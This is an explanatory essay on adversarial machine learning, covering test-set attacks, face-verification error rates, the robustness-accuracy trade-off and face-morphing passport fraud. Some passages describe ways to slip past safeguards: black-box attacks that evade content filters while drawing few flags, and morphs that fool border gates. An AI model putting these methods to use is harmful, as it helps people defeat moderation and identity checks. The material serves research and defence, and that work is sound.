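Ian Goodfellow rejected the volume argument in the subsection of Gilmer and colleagues' paper that was signed by him alone, writing that the volume of errors is not relevant in most cases. How often a model encounters its errors matters in ordinary machine learning, but in security it also matters whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them reliably, and transfer them to other models.

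His example was the single-step attack he published in 2014, which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a given image and ε, it produces exactly one altered image. That image is a single point in the space of possible images and has no volume, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it, and an attacker who knows the method can compute it directly.

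Goodfellow also argued that designers should decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness by approximating the conditions of actual use as well as they can, not by relying on an i.i.d. test set. Those conditions include how often an attacker will be present. He thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

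In his 2019 article, Goodfellow took the test set attack itself and turned it against the advice to reduce test error. He called the inputs of an attacker who keeps repeating one mistake correlated, since each one depends on the results of those before it. Take a CIFAR-10 model with a test error of 2% and an attacker who may submit 10,000 pictures. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake and then repeats it for the remaining 9,950, which brings the model's error rate to about 99.5%. In general, with m submissions, Goodfellow gives the error rate under attack as

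$$\tilde r=\frac{m-\frac{1}{r}}{m}$$

Raising the test error from 2% to 5% increases this figure from 99.5% to 99.8%. Goodfellow agreed that existing methods such as adversarial training do not help here and that many make things slightly worse by raising r. He thought the difference was too small to matter because the attacker wins almost every time in either case.

He calculated that the model would need a test error of roughly 10⁻⁴ to keep the error rate under attack to 5%. He thought this was impossible for many tasks, because enough pictures are ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would get more than one in 10,000 wrong.

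That target is too lenient. The formula uses the average number of tries, which is harmless when m is much larger than 1/r but misleading when the two are close. At a test error of 10⁻⁴, an attacker with 10,000 submissions has a 63% chance of finding a mistake, and sometimes finds it early. The error rate under attack is about 37% on average. Keeping it to 5% would require a test error of about 10⁻⁵, which strengthens Goodfellow's case.

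Goodfellow considered other defences and found that they fail for the same reason. If a model chooses its answers at random, with fixed probabilities for each picture, an attacker who finds a picture whose right label is not the most probable answer can keep submitting it and succeed at least half the time. Letting the model decline to answer when it is unsure lowers r but does not bring it to zero. Goodfellow concluded that any model that stays fixed after deployment is a "sitting duck".

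He proposed building models that keep changing while they are in use. As a toy example, he described a classifier that stores every picture it has seen and refuses to classify one a second time. An attacker can then use each mistake only once and has to keep searching for new ones, so the error rate under attack is at most r. This is much better than any fixed model can do, and it makes test error important again, because the attacker's success now depends on how many different mistakes there are to find.

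Goodfellow did not offer the toy as a practical defence. An attacker could add a little noise to make each copy look new. Honest users also often submit the same item, as when two people receive one email and both ask whether it is spam. An attacker with a private copy of the model could collect thousands of different mistakes beforehand and use each one once, causing an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow hoped later models would change unpredictably enough for such an attacker's knowledge to go out of date. He expected those models to need other protections as well, such as limits on how many queries each user can make.

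How much the repetition argument matters depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants to open one phone needs one success, and P(n) is the chance of getting it. A propagandist who wants a faked photograph to spread needs one fake that a detector classifies as real. They can then publish it everywhere, and the detector's result makes it more credible. A detector with 99% accuracy may therefore be little better against the propagandist than one with 95%.

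### When the error rate is a security figure

In face verification, a device decides whether a face belongs to the enrolled user. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the device accepts as one person. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the rate an "instrument of security policy". The system's owner controls the rate by setting a threshold for how similar two faces have to be. A stricter threshold admits fewer strangers but rejects the enrolled user more often. Evaluators report the two kinds of error separately, so readers can see which kind has changed, which a single test error would not show.

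In a test set attack on such a device, strangers show it their own faces. If N people each try once and their results are independent, the chance that the device accepts at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the false match rate. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives a chance of less than 1 in 1 million that a random person could unlock somebody's phone with Face ID. NIST used to require a rate of 1 in 1,000 for biometric logins. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened this to 1 in 10,000 when it revised its rules.

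| False match rate | 5 strangers | 100 strangers | 1,000 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (NIST's earlier rule) | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 (NIST's revised rule) | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Apple's upper limit) | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A gang with a stolen iPhone can't get beyond the first column, because Apple allows five failed matches before the phone demands a passcode. By default, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also require a service that has to limit guessing to disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failures. Biometrics have their own limits. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a lucky guess, for instance at a six-digit code, against the trouble of restoring access to people who have locked themselves out.

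These figures are for random strangers, but attackers can choose their accomplices. False matches occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains, and they occur even with pristine pictures. Grother shows results for one algorithm with an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, the rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. Five random strangers would together have a 0.015% chance of getting past this algorithm, but if the owner is a young man, five others from his country could have a chance of about 0.3%, some twenty times as high. Apple likewise warns that twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13 are more likely to produce a false match.

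The number of enrolled people matters too. Suppose a door opens for anyone whose face matches any of 1,000 employees. At a false match rate of 0.00003 per comparison, a random stranger gets in about 3% of the time. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* documents such a model for systems that compare a face with each entry in a list. Some search systems work differently, so evaluators have to measure their error rates directly.

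The false match rate does not measure the success of attacks that use masks, printed photographs or face morphing, in which an attacker blends two people's faces into one passport picture. Like test error, it is a lower bound on an attacker's success rate, because an attacker who can use a disguise can also choose not to.

### What a failed attempt costs

A rule or the consequences of failure can limit how many attempts an attacker makes. Goodfellow compares two attackers. One walks up to a guarded door wearing glasses designed to fool the face-recognition system, and risks arrest if they don't work. The other uploads faked pictures from anonymous accounts, at no risk, to see which ones a detector flags.

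Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, and that each failure ends the attacker's campaign with probability c. The chance of succeeding before being stopped is

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,c}$$

If every failure leads to arrest, an attacker's chance of success equals the error rate, so an attacker facing a 5% error rate is two and a half times as likely to succeed as one facing 2%. If only 1% of failures lead to arrest, their chances are 84% and 67%. If none do, both attackers eventually succeed. Test error therefore matters most where failure is dangerous for the attacker. But even at a guarded door, an attacker who can buy the same face-recognition software may practise at home until something works, and then go to the door only once.

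Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, applied this reasoning to attacks on content filters. They looked at black-box attacks that see only the filter's decision and alter a picture step by step until it passes. Researchers had ranked these attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argued that an attacker mostly pays for the flagged ones, the uploads that the filter recognises as forbidden, because these can get an account suspended. They proposed the measure

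$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where each Q is a number of queries, c₀ is the small cost of making any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. From Facebook's and Twitter's published rules they estimated that one account could make a thousand to ten thousand times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones.

Existing attacks did badly by this measure. In tests on ImageNet, half or more of their queries were flagged. One attack typically needed only 328 queries, but 244 of them were flagged. Many of the flags came from using binary search to find the boundary between accepted and rejected pictures. Binary search tests the midpoint of an interval, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. About half of those midpoints fall on the rejected side. Debenedetti and colleagues instead started from an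 accepted picture and moved towards the forbidden one in small steps until the filter rejected the result. This takes more queries but produces only one flag per search.

They tried the method on a commercial detector of adult images, allowing changes that were visible but left the content recognisable. The stealthier version made more queries than the original attack (311 versus 225), but fewer were flagged (79 versus 172). Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so on a platform with similar rules the attacker would use up about 12 accounts instead of 25.

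The test set attack can draw fewer flags than either. A troll who uploads one forbidden picture after another collects (1 − q)/q flags on average before one gets through, where q is the share of forbidden pictures that the filter misses. At q = 2% that is 49 flags, or seven accounts. At 5% it is 19 flags, or three accounts. The troll draws fewer flags than the stealthy attack's 79 whenever the filter misses more than 1.25% of forbidden pictures. The comparison is loose because the 79 is a median for one detector, and because the stealthy attacker chooses which picture to get through, while the troll has to accept whichever one the filter misses. But if the troll doesn't mind which picture gets through, a defence that raises q from 2% to 5% cuts the average number of flags by more than half.

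Later papers criticise even the stealthy attacks. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that they can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also costly. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders.

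## Whether training for robustness raises test error

The presumption against defences that worsen test error matters in practice only if training for robustness usually raises test error, as it did in the early results. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. Test error was 4.8% with ordinary training and 12.7% with adversarial training, which gave 45.8% accuracy under a twenty-step attack. An attacker submitting unaltered pictures would therefore need about 8 tries on average to find a mistake, instead of 21. On handwritten digits, test error rose much less, from 0.8% to 1.2%.

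Some of the increase in test error depends on the size of the network. A network needs a more complicated boundary to classify a whole norm ball around every picture correctly than to separate the pictures themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave every picture the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Large networks lost accuracy too, and researchers disagree about why.

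### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the conflict can lie in the data, so that no training method could remove it. In the simple case they constructed, a classifier has to work out a label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often, from a list of numbers. The first number is a reliable feature that equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are weak features, and each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is tiny.

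With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature points to the right label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging them shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03 on the correct side. A classifier that uses the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time, which is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An attacker who may change every number by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature to the wrong side. The average then points to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects the reliable feature, which is always close to +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

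$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

In 5% of ordinary examples, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of them. Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features in the remaining 95% of examples. Each one then becomes indistinguishable from an example of the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, which now gives the wrong answer, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 76%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% on both measures.

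More training data would not help, because even the best possible classifier for ordinary examples is fragile. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in simple classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain level of correlation.

### Classes that lie far apart

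Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures are not like this. In four collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured the l-infinity distance from each picture to the nearest picture of another class. If that distance is always more than 2ε, changes of up to ε can never make pictures of different classes identical, so a classifier can get every picture right, changed or not. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10's training set were 0.212 apart, more than three times the 0.063 required when ε is 8/255. A collection of house numbers met the condition after Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 pictures, two of which were duplicates with different labels.

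Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Their classifier assigns each picture to the nearest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves a picture by less than r, the picture is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic".

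The proof is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that it applies. The classifier in the proof depends on where each class lies, including pictures nobody has collected, but Yang and colleagues measured distances only within a finite collection. With thousands of dimensions, a finite collection can look well separated even when the source it was drawn from is not. In 60,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' model, with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with opposite labels would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is about seventy times the change the attacker needs, yet the trade-off still exists in that model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the source, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to show up in test sets.

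Another argument that an accurate and robust classifier exists comes from human vision. If people can't see a perturbation, it can't change their answer, so a person who labels the pictures correctly is already such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people do worse than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, the last few percentage points of clean accuracy may depend on those features.

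Yang and colleagues' experiments support their view better than the distances do. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of the test pictures. Under attack, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on the pictures it had trained on, but much less so on new ones. On the house numbers, dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%.

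### Too few training pictures

A large gap between training and test results often means that a model has too little data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how a shortage of data can cause adversarial training to raise test error, even when a perfect classifier exists. This is surprising because adversarial training only adds correctly labelled examples, which one would expect to help.

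Their simplest illustration is a model that multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. Suppose the true values of the first two weights are 1 and 0, and the only training example reveals only the third. Many weights fit that example, and training picks the smallest, so it sets the first two to 0. Suppose a second, correct example is then added, in which the first two inputs are both 1 and the third is 0. The right answer is 1, and the smallest weights that produce it are ½ and ½. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further from its own. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the second has a mean square more than three times that of the first, the model's predictions on ordinary inputs get worse overall. Enough further examples would determine both weights and remove the harm.

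Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As Raghunathan and colleagues increased the number of labelled training pictures, the gap in test error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank. Tsipras and colleagues had found an apparently opposite trend, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training pictures, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it as they added more. The two findings could both be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then vanishes. If the perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, the gap remains however much data there is.

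Labelling pictures is expensive, but unlabelled pictures are plentiful. Robust self-training makes use of them in three steps. A developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled pictures, uses its answers as labels for the unlabelled ones, and then runs adversarial training on both sets together. The new model learns to agree with the accurate ordinary model on typical pictures, and to keep the same answer when somebody perturbs them. Yair Carmon and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, taking them from the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same extra pictures and compared the results on both measures, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255:

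| Training method | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Without the extra pictures, robust training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. With them, the robust model came within 3.4 points of the original ordinary model. But the extra pictures also help ordinary training, which can reach 96.4% with them, so the fair comparison leaves a gap of 4.6 points. The extra data therefore removed a little under half of the loss. This is good evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the trade-off, but it doesn't show whether enough data would remove the rest.

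Developers can also run out of suitable pictures. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra pictures raised robust accuracy by only 1.83 percentage points. Extra pictures help only if they resemble those in CIFAR-10, and as a developer takes more from the larger collection, a smaller share of them show anything in CIFAR-10's ten classes.

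The effect on test error also depends on the kind of change a model has to withstand. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, using the most damaging of ten random versions of each picture. Robust accuracy against such changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Ordinary photographs may also be rotated, so training on rotated pictures plausibly helps with ordinary ones. The presumption that worse test error means worse security does not count against a defence like this, because test error fell.

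### Errors in noise and nearby errors

Robustness and accuracy look less like rivals when the test pictures are noisy. The formula that Ford and colleagues used to get from the error rate μ in noise to the distance d of the nearest error is easy to derive. With a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, a noisy copy crosses it if the noise moves the picture more than d in the direction of the boundary, and movement in any other direction makes no difference. If each pixel value receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the movement in any single direction also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. With Z as a standard normal variable and Φ(t) as the probability that Z is below t,

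$$\mu=\Pr[\sigma Z>d]=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The number of pixels affects only the total length of the noise, which grows with the square root of that number. This is why the nearest error can be so much closer than a typical noisy copy. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". With σ = 0.08, a typical copy was about 31 away from the original. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of about 0.25, and a deliberate search found one at 0.19. A search for any wrong label found an image labelled as another animal at 0.024. The error rate for one kind of mistake can therefore overstate the distance to the nearest error if a rarer kind lies closer.

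If the boundary is roughly flat, a defence can't move errors further from the input without also making them rarer in noise. Adversarial training does both. Ford and colleagues also found that training on noisy pictures, without any attack, moderately increased robustness. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken did nothing to reduce errors in noise, so a simple noise test would have exposed them. The link doesn't hold for Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which withstands small perturbations without doing better in noise because its boundary is far from flat.

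Whether a defence makes a model less accurate depends on the pictures in the test. An attacker with sharp photographs is more likely to fool an adversarially trained model than an undefended one. Grainy photographs may be less likely to fool it, but the same does not hold for foggy ones. Errors on noisy pictures are also hard to eliminate. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures, and it correctly classified 99.9% of the training pictures but only 77.5% of test pictures with the same level of noise.

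### The concentric spheres

For some artificial data, mathematicians can prove from the test error alone that errors must lie close to typical points. In one such dataset, Justin Gilmer and colleagues replaced pictures with random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to decide which sphere a point was on. A rule that measures the distance from the centre never makes a mistake, and a computer can generate unlimited training points. The networks' test error was below one in 100 million, yet an attacker who moved step by step along the sphere could still reach an error from typical starting points.

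In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction one chooses as north. Suppose a model's errors form a cap around the north pole of the inner sphere and cover a share μ of its surface. In n dimensions, the edge of the cap is roughly −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n above the equator. For μ = 10⁻⁸ and n = 500, this is 5.6/22.4, or 0.25. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart, so the errors are close to almost every point despite being extremely rare. A cap is the best case for the defender. If the errors form any other shape with the same area, at least half of the points on the sphere still lie within about 0.25 of an error. The only way to guarantee a greater distance is to reduce test error further.

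The proof relies on knowing exactly how the points are distributed, which nobody knows for photographs. Photographs do not cover a sphere evenly. If they formed tight clusters far apart, a model could get one whole cluster wrong and have no errors near the others. Ford and colleagues note that results of this type usually concern "toy" distributions. They add that similar limits might exist for real pictures, but that today's classifiers might still be too far from those limits for them to matter. In that case, adversarial training could raise both test error and robustness without contradicting the theory.

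### How large the cost is now

Bunzel compared undefended models with 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. For each benchmark, the table shows the most robust model on the leaderboard, the best undefended model, and the difference in their clean accuracy. The last column gives the average difference between all the defended models and undefended ones of the same or similar design.

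| Benchmark and limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best undefended | Cost (points) | Average cost, similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 21.0 | 17.5 |

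How much robustness raises test error on ImageNet depends heavily on which models are compared. The best undefended model has a test error of 9.0% and the most robust one 21.2%, so a test set attacker would need about 11 tries against the undefended model and 5 against the robust one. But most developers do not use the best model, and the most robust ImageNet model is only 3.8 points less accurate than the median undefended one. On CIFAR-10, combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one reduces the increase in test error to 4.3 points at the l-infinity limit. A few robust models are more accurate than an undefended model of similar design, by at most 0.4 points.

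A developer who wants l-infinity robustness can expect to lose about 4 to 6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 12 on ImageNet. The loss is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class instead of 5,000. This is consistent with a shortage of data causing much of the trade-off, although CIFAR-100's classes also look more alike.

The loss of clean accuracy from robust training has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of defended ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those from 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest year in Bunzel's comparison. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* describes progress towards perfect robust accuracy on the leaderboard as having plateaued. Smaller networks remain much less accurate. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*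 (2026), a recent method on a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 84% to 86% and a robust accuracy of around 50%. The 93.6% in the table comes from a much deeper network.

### Models that control robots

Vision-language-action models take a camera picture and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) cites an experiment in which perturbations of at most 16/255 cut the success rate of one such model, OpenVLA, from 95% to under 5% on simulated tasks. According to Tai, adversarial training of a finished model typically recovers 10% to 50% of the lost robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 5% to 15%.

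Tai also proved a general limit for these models, in terms of information. Capability is how much the model's action reveals about the action an expert would take. Robustness is how much the action under attack reveals about the action without one, minus a correction for cases where the action reveals the perturbation itself. Then

$$\text{capability}+\text{robustness}\;\le\;H(A^{*})+I(X;\tilde X)$$

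where H(A*) measures how varied the expert's actions are, and I(X; X̃) measures how much the attacked picture still reveals about the original. Tai concludes that robustness is never free. The limit is too loose to show this for existing models, however. Even in its tighter version, capability uses only 5% to 9% of the total for OpenVLA, and measured robustness uses less still. Both could grow several times over before the limit forced a choice between them, so it can't explain the accuracy that developers lose today.

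Some robot experiments show a much smaller rise in error. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports training a model to withstand disturbances to its movements, such as sudden spikes, rather than attacks on its camera. The success rate without disturbances fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%, while the average under disturbance rose from 44.5% to 53.3%. Doubling the strength of the disturbances in training lowered the undisturbed rate to 93.9% and brought no further gain under disturbance.

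Defences give only modest robustness to attacks on the camera picture. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) tested a real robot arm with printed adversarial patches in view, and the arm's average success on four tasks fell from 68.0% to 20.3%. Adversarial training for each task raised success under attack to 48.5%. Even without an attack, disturbances such as delayed movements and distracting objects reduced the seven undefended models in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) to between 50% and 65% of their normal success rate.

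## When a more accurate model is easier to attack

Training for robustness usually lowers accuracy, so making a model more accurate may also make it easier to attack. The model may rely more on patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily alter. It may become more tolerant of differences between pictures of the same person, which helps impostors as well as honest users. Or it may learn a new skill, such as reading, that an attacker can exploit.

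### Patterns that predict well and break easily

In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier relied on thousands of weak features that an attacker could reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its number tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if that remains true after the worst permitted change δ:

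$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]>0\qquad\qquad\text{robust: }\;\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0$$

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features are useful on their own by building a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. For each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, they picked a class at random and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified it as that class. They saved the picture under the new label, so one that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with their true labels. It classified 63.3% correctly. Guessing would get 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures got 95.3%.

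In a stricter version, they changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible features of these pictures would call the dogs in the test set cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test set correctly. It could only have learned to do this from the tiny perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures of the assigned class. Gabriel Goh later found that traces of visible features could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version, but they can't explain it in the stricter version, where visible features indicate the wrong class.

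Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, rebuilding the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack, so removing information from the pictures had made the network more robust.

A developer who cares only about test error will therefore end up with a model that uses fragile patterns, and an attacker who can change pixels will exploit them. Further gains in accuracy don't necessarily make a model weaker, because undefended networks already fail almost every time against a white-box attacker within the usual limits on pixel changes and have little robustness left to lose. An attacker who can submit only natural pictures gains nothing from these patterns, because they help the model on such pictures.

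One comparison suggests that network designs that learn better are easier to attack. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the mislabelled pictures and measured their accuracy on the ordinary test set. When the same designs were trained normally, the ones that had scored highest were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for a different network. But the accuracy scores come from training on mislabelled pictures, and the designs could rank differently in accuracy after normal training.

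Some adversarial examples don't exploit useful patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a network learns nothing that helps on ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", and a developer might fix them without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe artificial data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate and fragile.

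### One passport, two faces

Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *FATE MORPH Part 4B*, a NIST guide, why passport offices worry about face morphs, which blend photographs of two people. Where applicants may supply their own photograph, an accomplice can submit a morph of their face and the attacker's. The office then issues a genuine passport that both people can use, because the photograph looks enough like each of them to pass border guards and automatic gates. Morphs take little expertise to make and work best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

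Slovenian police reported in 2021 that they had seen more than 40 cases of face morphing, according to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*. A professional service had been getting Slovenian passports for Albanians who wanted to travel to Canada. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* adds that travellers paid €15,000 to €30,000, and that several passed through automatic gates before an alert Polish border guard caught one.

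A face matcher turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the directions in which two embeddings point. The cosine of the angle between them serves as a similarity score. It is 1 for identical directions and, in a good matcher, close to 0 for strangers. The gate opens if the live photograph and the passport photograph score at least s. Suppose a traveller's live photograph would score c against an ordinary passport photograph. If the passport instead holds a morph whose embedding lies exactly midway between the traveller's and a stranger's, the score drops to

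$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71\,c$$

so the gate still opens if c is at least 1.41 times s. An accurate matcher gives most genuine pairs a score well above s, because it has to recognise people who have aged or are standing in bad light. A morph uses up that margin. Accomplices who look alike need less of it. If their own embeddings have a similarity of 0.3, the factor rises from 0.71 to 0.81.

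Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, compared four open-source matchers, each set to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The table gives their results for one morphing program and for randomly paired people of the same sex and ethnicity and similar age. They report the first and last columns, and subtraction gives the share of morphs accepted.

| Matcher | Genuine pairs missed | Morphs accepted for both people | Sum |
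|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.4% | about 72% | 72% |
| ArcFace | 5.1% | about 27% | 32% |
| VGG-Face | 31.8% | about 10% | 42% |
| DeepFace | 78.4% | about 1% | 79% |

The fewer genuine pairs a matcher missed, the more morphs it accepted, which Kessler and colleagues call the "morphing attack paradox". The two weakest matchers are poor evidence for it. Deepface accepts few morphs because it rejects nearly everyone, including three in four honest travellers, so no border could use it. The sum of the two error rates, for missed genuine pairs and accepted morphs, shows no steady trend. Comparing MagFace with ArcFace gives better evidence, since both are good enough to consider using and the more accurate one accepted far more morphs. Two commercial systems were even more vulnerable. When Kessler and colleagues used ArcFace to choose similar-looking people to morph together, MagFace accepted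 about 95% of the morphs.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), the accurate matcher FaceNet accepted 83.3% of one set of morphs, while the less accurate VGG-Face accepted 22.0%. *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (2022) also found that better recognisers were more vulnerable.

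NIST has tested many more matchers. Its scientist Mei Ngan told a conference in 2020 that "the more accurate the algorithm, the more vulnerable it is to morphing attacks", as Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials’ trustworthiness a growing problem* reports. The individual results are less uniform. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, picked out four algorithms, all set to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000:

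| Algorithm | Genuine pairs missed | Morphs accepted for both people |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |
| Generic | 1.2% | 39% |
| Tinkoff | 2.4% | 11% |
| Cybercore | under 1% | 24% |

In the first two rows, the more accurate algorithm is about eight times as likely to accept a morph. But Cybercore's algorithm did better than the generic one on both measures, so an algorithm can have fewer misses without accepting more morphs.

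The trend over time is also mixed. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan showed in 2026 that leading developers' miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, while their matchers' vulnerability to morphs had improved little if at all. This may suggest that greater accuracy doesn't always make matchers easier to attack, although their vulnerability may already have been too high to rise much.

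Extra accuracy might even solve the problem if it came from distinguishing very similar faces. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) points out that a morph shows a third face, belonging to neither person, and that a matcher able to recognise this would not accept it. NIST similarly hopes that morphs will stop working once developers teach matchers to tell twins apart. Tests that pair people with random strangers contain few lookalikes, so a matcher can score very well on them without this ability.

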